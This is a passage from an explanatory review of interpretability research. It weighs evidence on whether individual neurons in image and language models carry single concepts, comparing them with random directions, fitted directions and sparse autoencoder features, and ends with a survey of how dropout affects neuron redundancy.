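Even so, none of these neurons carries a total such as 14. A neuron whose response repeats every ten can't distinguish 4, 14 and 24. Neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 can't distinguish 14 from 34 even when combined, so the model also needs longer periods. When the researchers copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, but 114 also became more likely. They suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds to answer questions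 about months.

Some of the neurons also don't fully carry the simpler property they seem to represent. The "even" neuron fires only when both numbers being added are even, so it misses the even totals of two odd numbers. If the two cases are equally common, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

The group does carry the total, sometimes even when the model's final answer is wrong. On months questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activations into an addition prompt produced the correct total in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model failed later, when it had to turn the total (30 in this example) into a month. But the 28 neurons probably aren't the whole group. When the researchers silenced all the others in the layer, most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that they had missed some neurons with long periods.

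Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may not use the same mechanism, but some evidence suggests that small groups of neurons are useful more widely. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a circuit in three other Llama models that handles arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. Removing the circuit disrupted the arithmetic, and the circuit could still do the arithmetic when the researchers removed other neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of small groups for other tasks, such as grammar and fixed phrases, and cites work in which neuron circuits were as compact as circuits made of SAE items.

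These results are evidence against the idea that a network always spreads a concept over thousands of neurons, as a random direction would. They are much weaker evidence that one neuron is enough to carry a concept, because a group of 28 neurons can be easy to find and still use a distributed code. People who cite such groups as evidence for "interpretable neurons" often conflate the two claims.

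### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata makes a much bolder claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are the right parts to study. He helped write the paper on multimodal neurons and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup.

His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as mixing unrelated concepts, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds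 that it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train.

The neuron's response to pool tables is better evidence for a shared V shape than a label that merely fits both cats and cars. If the network had put cats and cars on one neuron only because they rarely appear together, the neuron would have no reason to respond to pool tables. Yet an observer who sees only the neuron's activation still can't tell a cat from a car, so the neuron may represent "V shape" much better than it represents "cat". HeadTopics reports that a later revision of the essay says the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

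Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing encoded strings. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" there too.

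Superposition allows unrelated concepts to share a neuron with little interference if they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation each new meaning should resemble an older one. The examples of "diy" and "pr" fit recursive generalisation, but a few well-chosen neurons can't show which pattern is more common. To find out, someone would have to describe a random sample of neurons without knowing which explanation was being tested, then check the descriptions on new inputs.

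The idea of a branching generalisation can also explain too much. Dogs are related to hot dogs by name, and hot dogs to mustard by taste, so a neuron that responds to all three could count as one branching generalisation but still be a poor detector of dogs. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, answers that such a neuron has a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and helped write the sparse-probing paper, objects that this stretches the idea of a single meaning too far. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

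### Counting clean neurons

Cammarata also gives some counts of easily interpreted neurons, and the most striking is for InceptionV1. He says that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If that holds up, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original ones were hard to interpret, because the improved network had no more of them.

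Counts for language models are harder to compare. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI yielded interpretations for only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. It may instead reflect a different standard for success, since a neuron with "one main meaning" can also have others.

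In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A gated neuron can output positive or negative numbers, and each sign appears to count as one pole. If so, a neuron that is positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes would have two poles with one main job each, although many researchers would call it polysemantic. thezvi, who considers the essay an important contribution, points out that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%.

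In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as evidence that the model's computation uses relatively few neurons, and say that the study's short descriptions of neurons can predict strong activations. Predicting activations is a better test of a description than asking whether it sounds right. But success on strong activations doesn't answer Oikarinen and Weng's objection, which is about the weaker ones.

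Earlier descriptions of neurons did badly on stricter tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) evaluated descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The observational test was whether a neuron fires for the inputs that fit its description and only for those. If the description is "French text", the errors are French passages that don't activate the neuron and English passages that do. The causal test was whether changing the neuron's activation made the model behave as if the described concept had changed. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence under GPT-4's scoring had high error rates and little or no success on the causal test.

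Those descriptions came from the automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, so he is partly trying to explain why they failed. He blames weak tools and poor descriptions, and a bad description doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple meaning. For example, "cats and cars" would fail the observational test as a description of a neuron that detects V shapes. But better descriptions have to pass the same two tests before they can show that most neurons carry one concept.

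Outside researchers also doubt how much the new work explains. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people in the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Nanda's broader worry would remain even if the counts were right. He suggests in Hindustan Times that a neuron detecting pointed objects may look harmless but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but the addition neurons show the same problem on a small scale, since a full description of the neuron whose activation repeats every ten wouldn't show that the model had reached 14.

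## Are neurons better units than other directions?

Finding a neuron that responds to dogs is little evidence that neurons are special units if a randomly chosen direction would respond to dogs just as well. Most of the striking examples of single neurons lack that comparison. If neurons are no better than arbitrary directions, the sentiment neuron and the Spider-Man neuron were lucky finds, and researchers have no particular reason to study individual neurons rather than other directions.

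### Random directions

Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether neurons are better units than other directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers often judged a neuron by the images that activated it most strongly, so they did the same for random directions. According to the summary in *Net2Vec*, the top images for random directions also had something recognisable in common, so these directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

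A random direction can seem to represent a single concept even when it doesn't. Suppose a layer produces similar activations for pictures of the same kind, and there are 1,000 kinds. Each kind has its own average along a random direction, and the highest of these averages is typically more than three standard deviations above their mean. If activations vary little within each kind, the nine pictures that score highest along the direction may all show buses. An observer would then call it a bus direction, even if several other kinds of picture score almost as high.

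Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on labels instead of an observer's impression. Its more than 60,000 images are labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For more than half of the concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

To match neurons with concepts, the method first finds the threshold that a neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then marks the regions of each image where the neuron exceeds its threshold, and compares them with the regions labelled "dog":

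IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the number of pixels in both the neuron's region and the concept's region, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counted over many images. If a neuron marks 300 pixels, dogs cover 500, and 200 are in both regions, the IoU is 200/600, or 0.33. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that match at least one of its neurons.

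A good match requires much more than a page of similar pictures. If a layer has 13 × 13 positions per image, 60,000 images give about 10 million positions, so the top 0.5% contains about 50,000. But even a perfect detector of something that fills a tenth of every picture could not score above 0.05, because it can mark only 0.5% of the positions.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) uses this score to test whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions. The researchers randomly rotated a layer's activations, a change the rest of the network can undo so that its outputs stay the same. If typical directions were as interpretable as neurons, the rotated axes should match about as many concepts as the neurons did.

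The rotated axes matched fewer concepts than the neurons did. The researchers tested the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training it to recognise places. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation grew. Complete rotations also reduced the number significantly in versions of AlexNet trained on two other image collections. A complete rotation spreads each new axis over nearly all of the layer's 256 neurons, so a neuron that matched dogs contributes little to any one axis.

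Neurons in this layer therefore match labelled concepts better than random directions do, as one would expect if the ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis. This is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because the top images for a direction can share a theme even if the direction matches no labelled concept well. The test does not count coherent patterns that nobody labelled, but this limitation applies both before and after the rotation.

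### Directions fitted to a concept

Neurons beat random directions, but they may still be worse than directions that researchers have searched for. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi used the same collection of images and found that learned weightings beat single neurons on average. To mark where dogs appear, for example, they turned each neuron's response into a yes-or-no map with the 0.5% threshold, then added up the maps with learned weights. They chose the best neuron for each concept and fitted the weights on one set of images, then scored both on another.

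In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, weighted sums of neurons matched or beat the best single neuron for 88% of concepts when the task was to detect whether a picture contained the concept, and for 76% when the task was to mark where it appeared.

In principle, a weighted sum of neurons can always do at least as well as the best single neuron, because it can put all its weight on that neuron. Most of the cases where it did worse came from problems in fitting the weights. Single neurons were better at recognising 133 concepts, but 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. For marking locations, very small objects also caused problems. Single neurons were better at this task for 24% of concepts, but given these problems, that is weak evidence that those concepts have their own neurons.

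Fong and Vedaldi also measured how many neurons a concept needs by keeping only those with the largest weights and refitting the weights. For recognition, performance levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. For marking locations, it peaked at 8 for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. These concepts were spread over more than one neuron, but most needed far fewer than all 256.

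The best single neuron often missed its concept entirely. For example, in many pictures of dogs, the best dog neuron never reached its threshold and marked nothing. The learned weighting gave informative regions for most of the dog pictures that Fong and Vedaldi sampled, including some of its poorer results.

Even so, for 82% of the concepts with marked pixels, the neurons that matched the concept better by themselves also tended to have larger positive weights. A neuron that Network Dissection labels "dog" is therefore probably one of the larger contributors to the dog direction, though not the only one.

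The size of the advantage also depended on training. Learned weightings improved performance two to four times in networks trained on labelled pictures, but five to six times in AlexNet-type networks trained without human labels. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the networks trained without labels spread these concepts over more neurons. Training a network to name objects directly favours clear representations of them, which may have improved the performance of its single neurons.

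### Directions found without labels

The weightings may have had an unfair advantage because researchers fitted and tested them on the same concepts. Other studies avoid this by finding directions from the activations alone.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared neurons with principal components. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, the top 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance. It took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share.

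Neurons could not have captured more variance in this comparison than the same number of principal components, which are by definition the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. The size of the gap shows that the neurons vary together a great deal, but they can do so even when each has a clear meaning. For example, if two identical neurons respond only to dogs, the direction that weights them equally captures all of their variance, while each neuron captures half. Neurons with perfectly clear meanings would therefore also score poorly on this measure if they were redundant.

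To test interpretability directly, Dey and colleagues also showed 22 people two series of images for each direction, one ordered along the direction and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with neurons. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. This is only partly independent evidence, because the top components capture more variance than the top neurons, so removing them removes more of the layer's activity.

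The March 2026 revision of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study with human participants, with 481 recruits across three experiments. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. Participants chose which of the two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. The experiments covered 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

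To find a learned direction to compare with each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They split the layer's activations for those images into ten directions, using a method that allows no negative weights, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. For example, if a neuron responds to both cat faces and cars, this might produce a direction that responds only to cat faces.

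| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The first experiment had a flaw that Colin and colleagues also identify in earlier studies. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can pick the right answer by avoiding the monkey, without seeing what the other nine images have in common. In the later experiments, the researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories, which they concede only partly solved the problem.

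Participants would score 50% by guessing, so the scores overstate how often they saw the pattern. If they always answered correctly when they saw it and guessed otherwise, they saw it in about 52% of trials for neurons (a score of 76.2%) and about 70% for learned directions (85.1%), which is clearly better. The nine images came from the top 150 activations, so the design can't show whether either kind of direction has a consistent meaning at ordinary activation levels.

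The advantage of learned directions was greater in deeper layers. It also changed which network looked more interpretable. With neurons, participants did about equally well on the two networks, but with learned directions they did better on ResNet50. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely the learned directions aligned with neurons, on a scale from 0 for equal weights on every neuron to 1 for all the weight on one neuron:

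alignment = (√p − s) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons and s is the sum of a direction's weights divided by its length. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction with equal weights on 100 of them would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 would score 0.45. Concepts in ResNet50 therefore seem somewhat more spread out across neurons, so looking only at single neurons would make the network seem less interpretable than it is.

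The best-known comparison of this kind in language models is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a model with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on the layer's activations and focused on one with 4,096 items. One researcher then rated the interpretability of 162 neurons and SAE items, using examples from across the range of activations, and rated the SAE items substantially higher. Colin and colleagues point out that this researcher was the only rater and had co-written the study.

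Bricken and colleagues also had Claude write a description of each neuron or item and predict activations from it. The predictions were significantly better for SAE items. In another test, Claude used the description to judge whether the neuron or item made a given word more likely to come next. Half the words were ones the neuron or item strongly promoted and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE items and 58% for neurons.

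SAE items are easier to describe, but they only approximate the layer's activations. Replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstruction removed 21% of the benefit that the layer normally gives to the model's predictions. A much larger SAE with 131,072 items reduced this loss to 5.5%. Neurons have no such loss, because they are the layer's actual activations.

### Small circuits made of neurons

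Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that these results mean researchers should stop analysing neurons in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they compare neurons with SAE items on the different task of finding circuits, which are small sets of components that are enough to produce a particular behaviour.

The researchers studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" higher than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs.

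They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this gap, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activations. If the circuit is sufficient, the gap should stay about the same. They measured this as

faithfulness = (gap with circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in full model − gap with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. Suppose the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged, and 4.8 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact, to check whether other neurons could do the same job.

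About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests. This is a tiny share of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, especially because the researchers counted the same neuron separately for each word in the sentence. Circuits made of SAE items were about the same size.

Earlier studies had found that neurons did worse than SAE items, and Arora and colleagues blame this partly on where those studies measured the neurons. Llama's neurons are in blocks called MLPs. Each block computes the activations of 14,336 gated neurons. An output projection, a set of weights, then turns these activations into 4,096 numbers, which the model adds to a running list that later layers read. The earlier studies had treated those 4,096 numbers as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the 14,336 activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

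It matters whether we measure before or after the projection, because the SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, which gives the activations before the projection a privileged basis. Each number after the projection is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, and no nonlinear function acts on it separately. By the rotation argument, there is little reason to expect concepts to align with those numbers.

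If only one neuron matters for a task, a circuit can include it as a single item before the projection. The projection then spreads the neuron's contribution over 4,096 numbers. If the neuron's output weights are roughly random, a circuit would need about 1,800 of those numbers to keep 90% of the contribution, measured by squared length.

This result is a rough language-model counterpart to the rotation test. Measuring the layer along less suitable axes made a compact circuit look large. The projection also compresses the activations, so it isn't a pure rotation, but the difference is so large that it's hard to believe neurons are no better than arbitrary directions.

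The tie between neurons and SAE items is less secure, because it depended on how the researchers estimated each neuron's contribution. They first used integrated gradients, which changes an activation in small steps and averages the effect on the output. With this method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE items. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear functions with linear approximations while estimating contributions. They tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so the approximations can't have inflated the scores directly. But RelP helped neurons more than it helped SAE items, and another method might change the ranking again.

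The researchers used existing SAEs trained on the numbers after the projection, on the outputs of the attention layers and on the running list. None was trained on the activations before the projection, where the neurons did best. The study therefore shows that neurons can match commonly used SAEs, but it doesn't show that training an SAE on those activations would bring no benefit.

### Small circuits can contain unclear neurons

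A sparse circuit contains few components, but it can still consist entirely of neurons that are not interpretable, meaning that nobody can say what they respond to. A test that uses only sentences about athletes and secretaries does not show what else a neuron responds to. Similarly, a neuron that responds to several things can look like a dog neuron if it is tested only on articles about pets.

Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues shows that sparsity doesn't guarantee neurons with a single meaning. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model with one on-off neuron predicts the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word.

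If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the standard penalty for uncertain predictions, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no two neurons are ever active together.

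Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that individual neurons in their circuits have clear roles. They traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which presumably requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question they found 257 important neurons, and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

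The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron from the group for capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tested.

That is strong evidence that one neuron can have an understandable effect on a particular task. It is much weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the 23 neurons were only 9% of those found, and the researchers chose them for having meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections between neurons. In the agreement task, the researchers needed about 100,000 of them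 to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### High scores from untrained networks

Comparisons based on descriptions have another weakness, which particularly affects the case for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so their SAE items should fail any test of whether an SAE has found what a model learned.

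The researchers compared trained Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights. As a further control, they replaced each word's usual representation in trained models with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different representation every time it appeared. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each SAE. It was then given texts with certain words highlighted and used the description to classify whether the feature was active on those words.

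In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in smaller models. This fits an earlier check by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the trained weights of their one-layer model. The SAE for the shuffled model had many features for single words such as "file" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

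Items that respond to single words probably explain much of the result. Even a network with random weights treats different words differently, so an SAE can find an item that is active only for "file". Such an item is easy to describe and gets a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how specific the items were by calculating the entropy of each item's activation over words. This is zero if the item is active for only one word and three bits if it is equally active for eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if items there represent broader ideas, but tended to stay low in random models.

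Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average description score can't prove that SAEs have found learned concepts in a trained model, though they don't claim that SAEs fail to find them. The same worry presumably applies to neurons if researchers score their descriptions the same way, so a good score for neurons would need the same control.

Tests of how an item affects the output provide stronger evidence than good descriptions of when it is active. An SAE learns only from a layer's activations, not from what later weights do with them. Bricken and colleagues argue that if its items still have understandable effects on the next word, those effects must come from the model. Their result of 74% for SAE items against 58% for neurons favors SAEs, but it comes from a model with only one layer, where the link between a neuron and the next word is unusually direct.

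### Where the answer depends on the measure

In layers where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, neurons now seem to be better units than arbitrary directions. The rotation test supports this in image networks, and the large difference between circuits before and after the output projection suggests the same in a language model. But neurons are clearly not the best directions for recognising a concept that someone has already named. A weighted sum of neurons fitted to labelled examples usually does better, and the few cases where it does worse are largely due to a lack of examples.

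Researchers still disagree about whether neurons or directions learned without labels are better units, because they measure different things. People and language models find the learned directions easier to recognise and describe. But neurons can do about as well for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. For example, a neuron with no simple description can be essential for choosing between "has" and "have". Using neurons also avoids the errors of an approximate reconstruction.

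A fairer comparison would run both kinds of test on the same neurons and SAE features, with the SAEs trained on the activations before the output projection. It would also include random directions and an untrained network as controls, since either can produce results that look meaningful.

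## What dropout does to neurons in experiments

Dropout could make a network keep several copies of the same neuron, mix several concepts into each neuron, or represent fewer concepts. To find out which, researchers have compared networks trained with and without dropout, mostly small ones on simple tasks. The results fit copying better than mixing, but several of the measures don't distinguish between the two.

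### Early evidence of cleaner neurons

In their 2014 paper, Srivastava and colleagues compared two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and learned from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One used a dropout rate of 0.5 and the other no dropout, and they reproduced new digits about equally well. Each hidden neuron has one incoming weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. Many of the pictures from the dropout network showed strokes, edges or spots, while those from the other network showed little that a person could recognise.

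The neurons in the dropout network were also less active. Most had an average activation of about 0.7, compared with about 2.0 in the other network, and most individual activations were close to zero. The researchers had not added a penalty to encourage this, but dropout's own penalty may explain it. If a pixel should be blank, two active neurons whose contributions cancel still incur that penalty, so the network does better if both are inactive.

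Network Dissection provides a less subjective comparison by matching neurons with labelled concepts. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise places, once with its usual dropout and once without. The version without dropout had fewer neurons that matched objects and more that matched textures. This result comes from only one pair of networks. AlexNet also applies dropout only in its fully connected layers, and the researchers examined the last convolutional layer, so dropout never silenced the neurons they compared and could have affected them only through the layers above.

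Both results support the inventors' expectation that dropout would make single neurons more meaningful, but they don't show that one neuron is enough to recognise a concept. A neuron that detects a short vertical stroke is easy to describe, but its activity alone does little to distinguish between the digits 1, 4 and 9.

### Information that neurons share

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with ten networks in each condition. The two tasks were to copy the first of two on-off inputs and to compute the exclusive-or of both.

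The researchers took pairs of neurons and asked how much information each pair gave about the state of the next layer. They divided this information into three parts. Let I₁ be the information from one neuron alone, I₂ the information from the other, and I₁₂ the information from both together. Then

redundant = min(I₁, I₂)

unique = max(I₁, I₂) − min(I₁, I₂)

synergistic = I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂)

If two neurons are both on for dogs and the next layer registers only dogs, either neuron alone gives all the information, so the information is entirely redundant. If the next layer registers a dog only when exactly one of the two is on, and all four on/off patterns are equally common, neither neuron alone gives any information, so the information is entirely synergistic.

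In both the copying and exclusive-or tasks, dropout significantly increased the share of information in the hidden layers that was redundant, meaning that either neuron in a pair carried it. The combined share held by only one neuron or only by the pair together therefore fell. On the copying task, dropout also made the networks discard more of the second input, which was irrelevant. It didn't do this for exclusive-or, which needs both inputs.

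This is probably the most direct evidence for copying, but the redundancy formula compares only how much information the neurons carry, not whether they carry the same information. Suppose one neuron is on for dogs and another for cars, each independently half the time, and the next layer registers both. Each neuron gives one bit, so the formula counts one bit as redundant even though the neurons share no information. Dropout gives neurons equal influence in linear networks. If it also made the neurons in these experiments more equally informative, measured redundancy could rise without any copying. Proca and colleagues confirmed their results with a second measure of redundancy, but it gives the same answer in this example. They also cite an earlier study in which dropout made neurons more similar to each other, which is harder to explain without some copying.

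Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, used a different measure on larger networks. Total correlation adds up the entropy of each neuron, meaning its uncertainty, and subtracts the entropy of the whole group:

total correlation = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Two neurons that are each on half the time have one bit of entropy each. If they are independent, they have two bits together, so their total correlation is zero. If one is a copy of the other, they have one bit together, and their total correlation is one bit.

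The researchers trained ten pairs of MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers and ten pairs with three. The networks in a pair started from the same weights, but one used a dropout rate of 0.5 and the other used none. The researchers then estimated total correlation from the activations for one group of test images, mainly 4s and 9s.

| Network | Hidden layer | No dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
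| Two hidden layers | 1 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| | 2 | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers | 1 | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| | 2 | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| | 3 | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Total correlation roughly doubled in the later layers but fell slightly in the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that neurons in the first layer detect simple groups of pixels, which gain little from being spread across neurons, while later layers have more useful features to duplicate. They did not test this explanation.

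Total correlation also rises when neurons mix concepts. In the earlier two-neuron linear network, dropout favoured putting both "dog" and "car", with strengths of 3 and 1, on both neurons. Their activations would have a correlation of 0.5, compared with zero if each concept had its own neuron. A higher total correlation therefore shows that neurons share information, but they needn't be copies of each other.

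### Neurons that converge on the same weights

Comparing neurons' weights avoids this ambiguity, because two neurons with the same incoming weights must respond to the same inputs. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) studied how dropout makes neurons' weights converge on a few directions, which they call condensation. If one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are twice another's, both neurons are active for exactly the same inputs, and a single neuron could replace them. A layer of 1,000 neurons that point in only a few directions is therefore equivalent to a much smaller layer.

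One experiment tested how much of dropout's effect the penalty on squared contributions from the earlier calculation accounts for. It compared classifiers with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on the first 1,000 MNIST images. Some used dropout, and others had the penalty added to the error instead. Both kinds reached a test accuracy of over 88%, compared with 79% for a network with neither.

The penalty is lowest when the neurons contribute equally to the output for every input. They then rise and fall together, which makes them copies of each other. One kind of ReLU neuron usually can't produce the whole output, because each has a single flat boundary. The layer then needs several kinds of neuron, but it can reduce the penalty by having many copies of each.

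In Zhang and Xu's experiments, dropout produced this grouping even in networks whose starting weights were of a size that normally keeps neurons close to their random starting directions throughout training. The directions stayed scattered without dropout but clearly gathered into groups when it was used. In one experiment with tanh neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of a ReLU, only two orientations remained.

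The theory assumes a network with one output number, so the whole layer can serve one purpose. A network with thousands of outputs benefits more from having different neurons. Condensation also happens without dropout in networks with other starting weights. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) lists dropout as one of three perspectives on condensation and says that researchers don't yet fully understand it. A copied neuron is also no easier to interpret than the original, because if the original responds to both dogs and contracts, so does the copy.

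### Smaller groups of neurons

In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) compared an MNIST classifier trained without dropout with one trained at a relatively high dropout rate. They described the dropout network's representation as much less distributed, which seems to contradict the popular account that dropout makes representations more distributed.

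Their method treats each neuron as either on (+1) or off (−1). Any output that depends on such neurons can be written as a sum of products, for example

output = 2x₁ + 3x₂x₃

Here neuron 1 has an effect by itself, while neurons 2 and 3 have an effect only through whether they agree. The size of each coefficient shows how much its group of neurons matters jointly. A layer of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ groups, so the researchers used an algorithm that discards large collections of groups at once if their combined effect is too small.

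The algorithm also has to handle duplicate neurons. If neurons 1 and 4 are always on together, the output above could equally be written as 2x₄ + 3x₂x₃. The product x₁x₄ is also always 1, so multiplying any group by both neurons leaves its value unchanged but makes the group look larger than it is. The algorithm therefore leaves out any neuron that adds nothing to the group already found, and records it as redundant.

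As the dropout rate rose, the groups became smaller and the number of redundant neurons increased. Reing and colleagues say the groups shrink because a network that loses more neurons has to keep the relevant information in fewer of them. Another explanation is that dropout penalizes interactions between neurons, and the penalty grows with the size of the group, so training should replace large groups with single neurons and back those up with copies.

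The evidence for the "much less distributed" claim is weaker than the evidence for smaller groups, because the researchers judged it by eye from a diagram of two networks. The method also ignores how active a neuron is once it is on. Still, if dropout mainly produces copies, one would expect smaller groups and more redundancy.

### Fewer features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* examined whether dropout also reduces how many things a layer represents. Its networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 ReLU neurons, and the dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a signal that selected one group. The task was to compute the parity of that group, meaning whether its number of ones was odd.

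To count features, the researchers trained an SAE on the hidden layer. They added up each SAE item's activation over many inputs and divided it by the total for all items. This gives each item a share pᵢ, from which they calculated the entropy H and the number of effective features F:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = eᴴ

Four items with equal shares give F = 4. If one item has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

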